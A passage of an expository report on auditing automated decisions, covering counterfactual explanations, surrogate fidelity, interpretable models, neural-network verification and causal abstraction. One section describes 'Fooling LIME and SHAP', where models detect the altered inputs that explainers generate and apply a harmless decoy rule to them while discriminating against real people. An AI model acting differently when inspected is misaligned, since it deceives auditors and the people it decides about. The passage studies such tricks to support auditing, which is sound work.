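The EU's Court of Justice suggested counterfactual explanations, but many different changes could reverse a flag, so someone has to define which is smallest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered case *x*′ that minimises

λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

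where *y*′ is the desired output. They raise λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. For the distance *d*, they divide the change in each fact by the fact's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median) and add the results.

The national's total of 12 has to fall by 2, to 10. If the typical deviation is 4 for income gaps and 1 for savings, cutting the gap by 2 counts as a change of 2/4 = 0.5, while cutting savings by 2 counts as 2/1 = 2. The smallest change is therefore a gap of 5 instead of 7. If the deviations were reversed, the claimant would read in the letter that savings of 3 would have avoided the flag. Both statements are true, and a reviewer can confirm either with one query.

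For the foreigner under the faulty network, the gap has to fall from 7 to 4 to reverse the flag. Changing nationality alone would not reverse it, so the search will probably leave nationality out. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute such as race shows that the decision depended on it, but that the attribute may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

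They demonstrated the first half of this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. To get an average prediction, one Black student would have needed to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and to be white. The distance measure mattered here too. A version that ignored the different scales of the inputs gave another student a target of 8.4 for their earlier grade average, when the five students in the example had averages between 2.4 and 3.7.

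### What fidelity measures

*Fidelity* is a surrogate's agreement with the model it imitates. For yes-or-no decisions, it is usually the share of cases on which the two give the same answer. A surrogate that agrees with a model on 97 percent of 100,000 claims gives a different answer on 3,000 of them. If 5,000 of the claims come from foreigners and all the disagreements are among those 5,000, fidelity is 100 percent for nationals and 40 percent for foreigners.

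The benefits agency could exceed 97 percent fidelity without fitting a model. It could offer its written procedure as a surrogate for the faulty network and truthfully report that the two agree in 99 percent of cases, but the other 1 percent would include every breach of the procedure.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, so any useful explanation must be wrong in some cases. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, add that the errors tend to occur in cases close to the threshold, where people most need an explanation.

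Even if a surrogate's outputs always matched the original model's, the two could reach them for different reasons. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, the reoffending score at issue in *Loomis*. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that does not. A surrogate can therefore make a model look biased when it is not, as well as hide bias that exists. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

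### Models built to pass inspection

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether someone could deliberately hide discrimination from both methods. They exploited the fact that the altered copies LIME and SHAP generate often look unlike real cases. Their models had three parts: a rule that decided purely on race or gender, a harmless decoy rule that used an unrelated fact, and a detector that guessed whether an input was real. The models applied the discriminatory rule to real people and the harmless one to the altered copies.

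The researchers built the models on 90 percent of each of three datasets and tested them on the rest. The table gives the results with one decoy.

| Dataset | LIME shifted from the true reason to the decoy | SHAP shifted away from the true reason | Model still matched the discriminatory rule (LIME version / SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% / 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% | 100% / 75% |
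| German Credit, 1,000 applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% / 80% |

For one defendant, race had a LIME weight of −0.42 before the manipulation and 0 afterwards. SHAP was harder to fool, and models built to fool LIME did not fool it. With two decoys, the manipulation displaced race as SHAP's top-ranked feature for only 67 percent of COMPAS defendants, and models that fooled SHAP often departed from the discriminatory rule.

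The COMPAS model predicted reoffending for real defendants according to race alone. A reviewer who ignored the explanations and counted decisions by race would have seen this at once. A reviewer with the code could also have found the detector. A reviewer who receives only explanations is most at risk of being misled, even if a valid cryptographic proof comes with them.

Later work has improved the defences without fully solving the problem. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS test and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias better. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the test with a measure called AXE, which scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones every time. Such a ranking helps a reviewer only if the correct explanation is among the candidates.

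*Fairwashing* can also mean giving auditors misleading explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one warning sign, which is a surrogate that is much less faithful for some groups than for others. The sign is ambiguous because any imperfect surrogate will fit some groups worse. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

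### Different methods, different reasons

Explanations can mislead without anyone tampering with the model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

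The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different kinds of model. One measure of agreement is the share of top facts two explanations have in common. If one lists income gap, savings and region, and the other lists income gap, savings and age, agreement on the top three is two-thirds. In a separate study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

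Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, showed how much explanations depend on details that a reviewer might never ask about. They trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two models made the same prediction 94 percent of the time, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a person for whom their predictions matched. On breast-cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

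*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on a class of attribution methods that includes SHAP. These methods produce numbers that add up to the model's output, and their attribution for two models added together is the sum of the models' separate attributions. If the family of models is flexible enough, such a method can give exactly the same attribution to a model in which slightly higher savings raise suspicion and to one in which they lower it. Someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess which of the two made the decision. A claimant who reads "savings: +4" therefore can't safely infer that lower savings would have helped. They would have to resubmit the claim with lower savings to find out.

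*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when facts are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable and complete. If income gap and savings tend to rise together, one model may rely on the gap and an equally accurate one on savings. A faithful ranking must put the gap first for one model and savings first for the other. A stable ranking can't change between the two models, so it must leave the two facts unordered, and so it is incomplete. A reviewer with the archived network can give up stability, because only one model made the decision. That option fails if the agency has retrained the network and produces its explanation from the new version.

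### When the explainer has an interest

Bordt and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from this ambiguity by distinguishing cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank has no incentive to reveal a flaw, and it chooses the explanation method, the settings, the background data and, within limits, the model itself. Each choice can be defensible, so the bank can pick a flattering explanation without faking anything, and an outsider has no "correct" explanation to compare it with.

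In their view, giving an examiner more access does not make the explanation useful. The examiner has to be able to query the model to check whether an explanation relates to it at all. But an examiner with that access would do better to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing error rates between groups on data the examiner chooses.

The simplest reply from defenders of post-hoc explanations is that these explanations have found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on messages it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Bordt and colleagues accept this use because the people explaining the model wanted to find its faults.

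*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and treats explanations as one signal alongside other checks. This training would spare developers the confusion of conflicting explanations. In a dispute, however, an agency could train its model until every method gave the same convenient answer, which would remove the warning that disagreement provides.

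Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals on the different ground that a claimant can use them without understanding the network. A claimant who learns that a gap of 5 would have avoided the flag can check whether the figure of 7 is right, or change their circumstances. This defence survives much of the criticism because a counterfactual is true or false of the network, and anyone with query access can find out which. But the agency can still choose which true counterfactuals to give. The two sides disagree less about discrimination than they seem to, since Wachter and colleagues also say that large-scale statistics are probably better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

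Bordt and colleagues' strongest claim is that a complicated model has no unique, true reason for a decision. The agency's network has a definite mechanism, and anyone can follow its two units from input to flag. But there is no unique way to compress a large mechanism into a few numbers. Their objection therefore applies less to a model small enough to need no compression.

### Deciding with a model people can read

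Rudin proposes using such models wherever the stakes are high. She calls a model *interpretable* if its designers have restricted its form so that people can understand it. The restriction depends on the field. For records of meaningful facts, several forms are common. A small decision tree reaches a prediction through a few yes-or-no questions. A scoring table assigns points and converts the total into a risk. An additive model has one curve for each fact and adds up the values, so a reader can inspect each curve separately.

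One of Rudin's examples is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS learned this list, which looks like a rule of thumb, from data on Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is hard in principle, but CORELS finished it in under a minute on these data.

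A scoring table from another program, RiskSLIM, predicts arrest within three years of release. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, for a predicted risk of 73.1 percent. Ten years later, a reviewer with the table and the person's record could redo the calculation on paper, without a zero-knowledge proof.

Readable models also make bad data easier to spot. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. A defendant can check two facts much more easily than 130. A judge can also see what a short table leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, which many judges may not know.

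If the benefits agency used a scoring table, a reviewer could see whether it included nationality, which would answer the question about the intended procedure more directly than any surrogate could. The table would not show whether postcode or another permitted fact was acting as a proxy for nationality. People also make mistakes with readable models. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct the model's errors.

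### The case for a right in criminal trials

Garrett and Rudin argue that courts and legislatures should presume that any AI used in criminal cases will be a "glass box", a model that people can fully understand. The government would have to justify any exception with strong evidence.

Garrett and Rudin base this on defendants' existing rights to confront witnesses and to receive evidence that helps the defence, including evidence that undermines a government expert. They argue that neither right helps much if the expert cannot explain the model's output. They also report that Broward County apparently used the wrong COMPAS score for years, applying one designed for parole to people awaiting trial.

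Garrett and Rudin's most concrete evidence is about secrecy. New York City's medical examiner used a program to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. In one case, the prosecution wanted to tell jurors that a mixture was 972,000 times more probable if it included the defendant's DNA. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, experts found serious flaws in it, and the office stopped using the program. But as Garrett and Rudin acknowledge, this was ordinary software that the city refused to show anyone. The case supports disclosure more clearly than it supports a ban on complex models.

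Rudin uses the term "black box" both for models that are too complicated to understand and for models that are merely secret, and the distinction matters for intelligence agencies. If an agency screened cargo with a classified scoring table, an inspector with clearance could work out why the table flagged a shipment, even though the public could not see it. Rudin doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people gaming a model, because a well-designed score should improve only when the underlying behaviour does. That is plausible for credit scores but much less so for cargo screening, where smugglers could improve a shipment's score just by rerouting the ship.

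*From understanding to justifying*, an article on forensic evidence, gives the strongest practical reason for exceptions to a glass-box rule. It reports that in most forensic fields, no statistical model is both explainable and able to state the strength of the evidence as experts need to. In biometrics, which includes face comparison, deep networks state that strength well, and researchers can validate them. A strict rule would leave courts in those fields with human experts, who are more prone to bias.

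### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Lundberg and Lee, like Krishna and colleagues, assume that complex models are often more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for *tabular* data, meaning records with a column for each meaningful fact. She reports that the three rules from CORELS and the 130 factors of COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false predictions in Broward County. In her work on New York's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1 percent between algorithms, and she gained more by using readable results to find and correct errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead, found no loss of accuracy, and won a prize.

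According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best neural network. The FICO result is a fairer test, but it comes from one dataset and from Rudin's own team. She also cites a 2013 comparison by Tollenaar and van der Heijden to support her view that simple and complex methods predict reoffending about equally well. Together, these results are good evidence that simple models can match complex ones for reoffending, and reasonable evidence that they can for credit. They do not establish how much accuracy an agency would lose by using a simple model to detect fraud, where patterns may be more intricate and change as people adapt.

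Rudin gives a general reason to expect the loss to be small. When data are limited, many models usually have nearly the same accuracy. Together they are called the *Rashomon set*, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. But because the models vary, equally accurate ones can disagree about individuals, as the two diabetes models did on 6 percent of predictions. A readable replacement could therefore be as accurate as the agency's network and still reverse a particular claimant's flag. It also could not explain decisions the network had already made.

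Shen warns that a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a stronger black box. Rudin suggests two rules that don't require settling that dispute in general. The first would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second, stricter rule would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under either rule, the benefits agency would have had to try a scoring table before it bought a network, and the reviewer would find the comparison on file.

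### Why text and images are harder

A scoring table works because entries such as "undeclared savings" mean something by themselves. Even a short table of points for pixels would be useless to a reader, because a single pixel has no such meaning. The usual substitute is a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A saliency map does not show how the network used the parts it highlights.

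Counterfactual explanations also work poorly for image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues note that the smallest change that reverses a classifier's answer often consists of tiny, scattered adjustments that people can barely see. A defendant gains nothing from learning that a face-recognition program would have picked someone else if a few hundred pixels had been slightly darker.

Words carry more meaning than pixels, but much of that meaning depends on their order. A table that assigned points to words would give "the buyer supplied the programme" and "the programme supplied the buyer" the same score, though only the first describes the buyer as a supplier. Models that account for word order convert words into long lists of numbers with no plain meaning, and LIME's explanations of text go back to which words were present.

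For images, Rudin proposes building the explanation into the network. Chen, Li and colleagues added a final layer that compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. The network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. It calculates the label from a weighted sum of these similarities, so nobody has to construct an explanation afterwards. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. But the layers underneath, which determine what counts as similar, are still an ordinary neural network, so a reviewer can see which parts the network matched but may still be unable to say why.

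## Mathematical proof that a network obeys a rule

Software can sometimes prove mathematically that a network obeys a rule, even when the network is too complicated for anyone to read. Such a proof, called *verification*, shows that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range, including claims that nobody has submitted yet. A cryptographic proof that a network ran covers only one run on one input.

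### What a verifier takes in and returns

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It searches for a *counterexample*, an input in the range for which the property fails. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) specify an unsafe output instead of a desired property, and ask whether any input that meets a given condition can produce it.

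The verifier may return a proof that no counterexample exists, or a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. It may also return no answer, because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to prove that changing a claimant's nationality alone never changes the flag. Write F(*g*, *s*, *n*) for the network's decision, with 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. The property is then

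F(*g*, *s*, 0) = F(*g*, *s*, 1) for every *g* and every *s* from 0 to 20.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calls this kind of property *individual fairness*. To check it, a verifier can compare two copies of the network that receive the same income gap *g* and savings *s* but different nationalities. The national's total is *g* + *s*. In the sound network, the foreigner's total is (*g* + *s* + 3) − 3, which is also *g* + *s*, so the copies agree on every possible claim.

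The faulty network adds 1 to a foreigner's total, so the verifier could return a gap of 7 and savings of 2.5 as a counterexample. With those values, a national's total is 9.5 and a foreigner's is 10.5.

The proof for the sound network stops at the edge of the range. It gives no assurance about a claimant with savings of 25.

### Bounds that cover every input at once

Larger networks do not reduce to one line of algebra, and no computer can try every number between 0 and 20. Verifiers instead use *abstract interpretation*. They replace the exact set of values a unit could produce with a simpler set that is certain to contain it, then carry that set through the network. The simplest choice is an interval with a lower and an upper limit.

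Take a network with two units, and let *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1:

f(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*).

The difference *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. Adding the upper limits gives an upper bound of 2 for f, but f is the distance between *x* and *y*, which never exceeds 1. The interval calculation does not account for the fact that *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* are opposites and cannot both be positive.

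If the rule were "f never exceeds 1.5", a limit of 2 would not prove it, even though the rule is true. The verifier can recover the true limit by splitting the inputs into two cases:

- If *x* ≥ *y*, the first unit gives *x* − *y*, which is at most 1, and the second gives 0.
- If *x* < *y*, the first unit gives 0, and the second gives *y* − *x*, which is at most 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so f is never more than 1.

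Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method called CROWN, which puts a sloping line above each unit instead of a flat limit. If a unit's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, then

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

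Here *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, so max(0, *z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 + (*y* − *x* + 1)/2, which equals 1 because the *x* and *y* terms cancel. Other verifiers use *zonotopes*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as sets of points reachable from a centre by moving limited distances along fixed directions. Zonotopes also preserve links between values that depend on the same inputs.

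Sloping lines usually leave some slack. When *z* is 0, for example, the unit gives 0 but the line gives ½. Plain intervals are much worse in deep networks, because each layer widens the error of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of some test networks. The output limits moved by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

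### Splitting, and why it gets expensive

Every max unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its input. Thirty units have more than a billion combinations of on and off, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, and a unit whose input is always positive doesn't need to be split into on and off cases. *Branch and bound* therefore computes bounds first, splits into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive, and then computes tighter bounds for each case.

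A verifier can also split the inputs into smaller groups and bound the output for each. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. An applicant gets a positive decision if the output is above 0. Over all inputs, the bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both ranges include 0, so they don't show whether gender can change a decision. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges lie above 0, so every applicant gets a positive decision regardless of gender. That certifies 12 of the 30 possible pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. There is a counterexample among the lower scores, where a woman with a score of 1 and three years' experience gets a positive decision and the matching man does not.

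The program FairQuant reports the share of the input range that it has proved fair, the share it has proved unfair and the share still undecided. Bounding the two groups separately can leave cases undecided even when the network is sound, as the agency's is. Both nationals and foreigners can have totals from 0 to 40, and however finely a verifier divides the claims into boxes, some boxes will include totals on both sides of the threshold of 10. Comparing the two totals directly proves that the network treats both groups alike, because the difference is always 0.

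A *sound* verifier never reports a proof of a false property. Interval and sloping bounds are sound but *incomplete*, since they may fail to prove a true property. A *complete* method always reaches a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Branch and bound can do this for networks of max units.

Verification may take a very long time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof, from the paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates into a network a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, such as "*p* or *q* or *r*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the ReLU unit max(0, 1 − *p* − *q* − *r*) gives 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network that adds up one such unit per condition gives 0 exactly when every condition holds, and extra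 units can exclude inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody knows a method whose running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, and branch and bound can take exponential time.

This describes the worst case. In the 2026 verification competition, four programs solved all 100 test networks that the organisers built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

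### What verifiers achieved in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the competition's results. In the main track, thirteen programs attempted 3,373 queries, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 queries, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

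| Network | Weights | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice meets a stated condition across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 100% of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range, or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 100% of 62 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 98.6% of 69 |
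| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 100% of 18 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the image do not change the label | 127 | 33 | 80% of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the label | 123 | 0 | 61.5% of 200 |

"Settled" includes failures. All 186 collision-avoidance queries got an answer, but for 47 of them the answer was that the network broke the rule.

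The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG-16. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain more kinds of operation that are hard to bound. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result calls for caution because the organisers of this test had removed most cases with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to detect, and because ACT gave ten wrong answers in other tests.

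The image tests concern *local robustness*, meaning that the label stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. Developers can train networks to make this easier to prove, but many images are still mislabelled or left without a proof. One classifier trained this way labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct label stable for 66 percent. For another, trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Across six such networks, 5 percent of 60,000 queries were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

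### Who checks the verifier

Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and one newcomer gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries with no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI programming tool, Claude Code, write it in two months.

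These counts may miss some false proofs. Ladner and colleagues usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another program finds a counterexample. A court therefore has more reason to trust a counterexample than a claim that none exists, because a counterexample is a *certificate*, evidence that another party can check without trusting whoever produced it. The claim that none exists is a certificate only if the verifier also writes out a proof that a separate program can check. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

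Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the computer running the network rounds numbers. The agency should therefore state its property with a small margin around 10 if it wants the proof to hold on the machine that makes the decisions.

### How far this is from a language model

Verifiers still cannot handle GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a whole, even though it has 124 million weights, fewer than VGG-16. Ladner and Althoff (2026) explain in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that bounds often become too loose to be useful when a verifier carries them through all the layers, so they verified separate components, one layer at a time, in GPT-2 and a few models with one or two billion weights.

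*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks GPT-2's choice of next token, but only for tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. Its method needs a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the false results in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, but it also cut the success rate at one distance from 54 to 40 percent. These tests don't prove that the method never gives false results.

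The number of inputs a proof must cover is another obstacle. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model might have to try every text the proof covers. A feasible proof needs a set of texts with some structure, such as all texts that fit a given pattern.

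The network may also not obey the rule. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21 percent of cases. If an intelligence agency wanted proof that harmless rewording of a cargo record never changes a language model's verdict, a better verifier might only show sooner that it sometimes does.

Verifying a small filter attached to a language model is more realistic. In one of the competition's tests, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights sorts them. One version of the network recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. The verifier must show that every point in a box around reworded versions of a sentence gets the right label. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs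 do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a rewording that lands outside the box has no guarantee.

### Why a fairness proof leaves the procedure open

Individual fairness differs from local robustness because it concerns a change of nationality for every claim, rather than small changes around one input. Kim and colleagues note that extending a robustness test to the whole range of inputs would require the network to give everyone the same answer.

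Ordinary networks often fail the fairness test. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes an earlier study of 25 classifiers in which the verifier found 19 unfair, left 6 undecided and proved none fair. Zhang and Sun instead start training from a network that is already provably fair and restrict each update so that it stays fair. Such a starting point is easy to find, they note, because a network with every weight set to zero treats everyone identically. That network is useless, however, just as an agency network that never flagged anyone would pass the nationality test perfectly without following the written procedure.

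Deleting nationality from the inputs also guarantees that the network passes. Suppose the agency does this but adds the claimant's district, and the retrained network adds 1 to the total for anyone in certain districts. If 80 percent of foreign claimants and 10 percent of nationals live in those districts, most foreigners still get the extra 1. The proof remains valid because nationality itself doesn't affect the total, even though district now serves as a proxy for it.

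The agency could use the verifier to check whether district affects the flag, but someone would have to suspect district first. If fraud really is more common in some districts, the agency would also have to decide whether to allow the effect. Zhang and Sun describe the complex correlations between sensitive and other facts as a central difficulty. A rule requiring similar flag rates for both groups would expose the district effect, but because that rule is about a population, its proof would depend on an assumption about who applies for benefits.

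For the invented agency, there is a stronger property to prove:

F(*g*, *s*, *n*) = 1 exactly when *g* + *s* > 10, for every claim in the range.

The sound network passes this test, but the network that flags nobody and the one that penalises districts both fail it. A proof of this property would show that every flag in the range agrees with the written procedure.

DWP could not write such a rule for fraud, because fraud depends on what a claimant knew and intended, and on facts that may not be in the record. An agency in that position can verify narrower rules, for example that nationality never changes a flag or that higher undeclared savings never remove one, but a network can satisfy both and still flag the wrong people.

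### Where a guarantee is worth having

The best candidates for verification are narrow systems whose engineers can state what must never happen. The collision-avoidance networks take five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and choose one of five pieces of advice. Testing a million situations would still leave others untested, and one of those could lead to a crash. Verification either proves that no such case exists or finds one for engineers to fix. Aviation authorities demand strong evidence before they approve a safety-critical function, which is why the aerospace company Collins supplied the networks that estimate the life of aircraft parts.

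A random test could likewise easily miss the few foreigners whom the faulty benefits network treats unfairly, but a complete verifier would find a case however rare it was. Guarantees are also valuable against an opponent who searches for weaknesses, such as a smuggler who keeps adjusting a cargo record until the classifier lets it through.

Verification is already practical for agencies that use small networks on tabular records. FairQuant often finished within seconds on networks trained on standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending, including COMPAS data. Rudin's objection still applies, since an agency with so few inputs might do better with a scoring table that needs no verifier. But if an agency has already used a network to make decisions, and committed to the weights at the time, a reviewer can verify that exact network years later.

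In principle, such a proof is possible even when the network is secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a system obeys a public rule without revealing the system, though its tests cover communication and scheduling protocols, not neural networks. With a comparable tool for networks, an intelligence agency could publish a rule for its cargo classifier and prove that the classifier obeys it while keeping the weights secret.

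Even a proof that the network satisfies the agency's full formula covers only the flags it outputs. If the procedure also forbids using nationality in any calculation, the reviewer has to examine the steps inside the network.

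## Comparing a network's internal steps with the intended procedure

A written procedure describes steps as well as answers. The benefits agency's procedure calculates an income gap, adds undeclared savings and compares the total with 10. If the network follows the same steps, some part of it should correspond to the income gap, and changing that part should affect the flag in the same way as changing the income gap in the procedure. Such a match is a *causal abstraction*, a correspondence between a network and a simpler algorithm under which changing corresponding parts has corresponding effects. Searching for these matches is the most direct way to check whether a model followed its intended procedure, and is part of *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned.

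### Swapping one quantity between two claims

The reviewer starts by writing the procedure as a small *causal model*, a list of quantities with a rule for computing each one:

- income gap = recorded income − declared income;
- total = income gap + undeclared savings;
- flag = yes if the total exceeds 10, otherwise no.

Suppose the network receives recorded and declared income as separate inputs, so it has to compute the gap between them itself. The reviewer takes two claims from the archive and works out what the procedure would do if claim A kept its own savings but had claim B's income gap.

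| | Income gap | Savings | Total | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Claim B | 9 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Claim A with B's gap | 9 | 3 | 12 | Yes |

The reviewer then does the same thing inside the network. They run it on claim B and record the values in the part they think holds the gap. They then run it on claim A, pause partway, overwrite that part with the recorded values, and let the run finish. A network that follows the procedure must now produce a flag. Neither claim gets a flag by itself, so the network can't pass by repeating claim B's answer.

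Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it formally. Overwriting a value halfway through the network's computation shows whether the later steps depend on a separate gap. Typing new incomes into claim A would show the reviewer only which flag the network gives for those incomes.

One swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the procedure's prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a network, but points out that the theory does not specify which swaps to test. A network can therefore score well if most of the chosen swaps are easy to pass. For example, if the reviewer copies B's savings of 0 into claim A, the total falls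 to 2 and the procedure predicts no flag. A network that never flags anyone passes that test, and it scores 90 percent if 90 of 100 swaps are like this.

### Finding the gap inside the network

Networks seldom keep one quantity in one unit. Suppose the agency's network has two internal units,

P = 2 × gap + savings  and  Q = gap + 2 × savings,

and flags the claim when P + Q exceeds 30. P + Q is three times the total, so every flag is correct. Claim A gives P = 7 and Q = 8, and claim B gives P = 18 and Q = 9. A reviewer who guessed that P held the gap and copied only P would get 18 + 8 = 26 and no flag, and would wrongly conclude that the network does not follow the procedure.

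What the reviewer needs is an *alignment map*, which converts the units' values into the procedure's quantities and back. Here the map is

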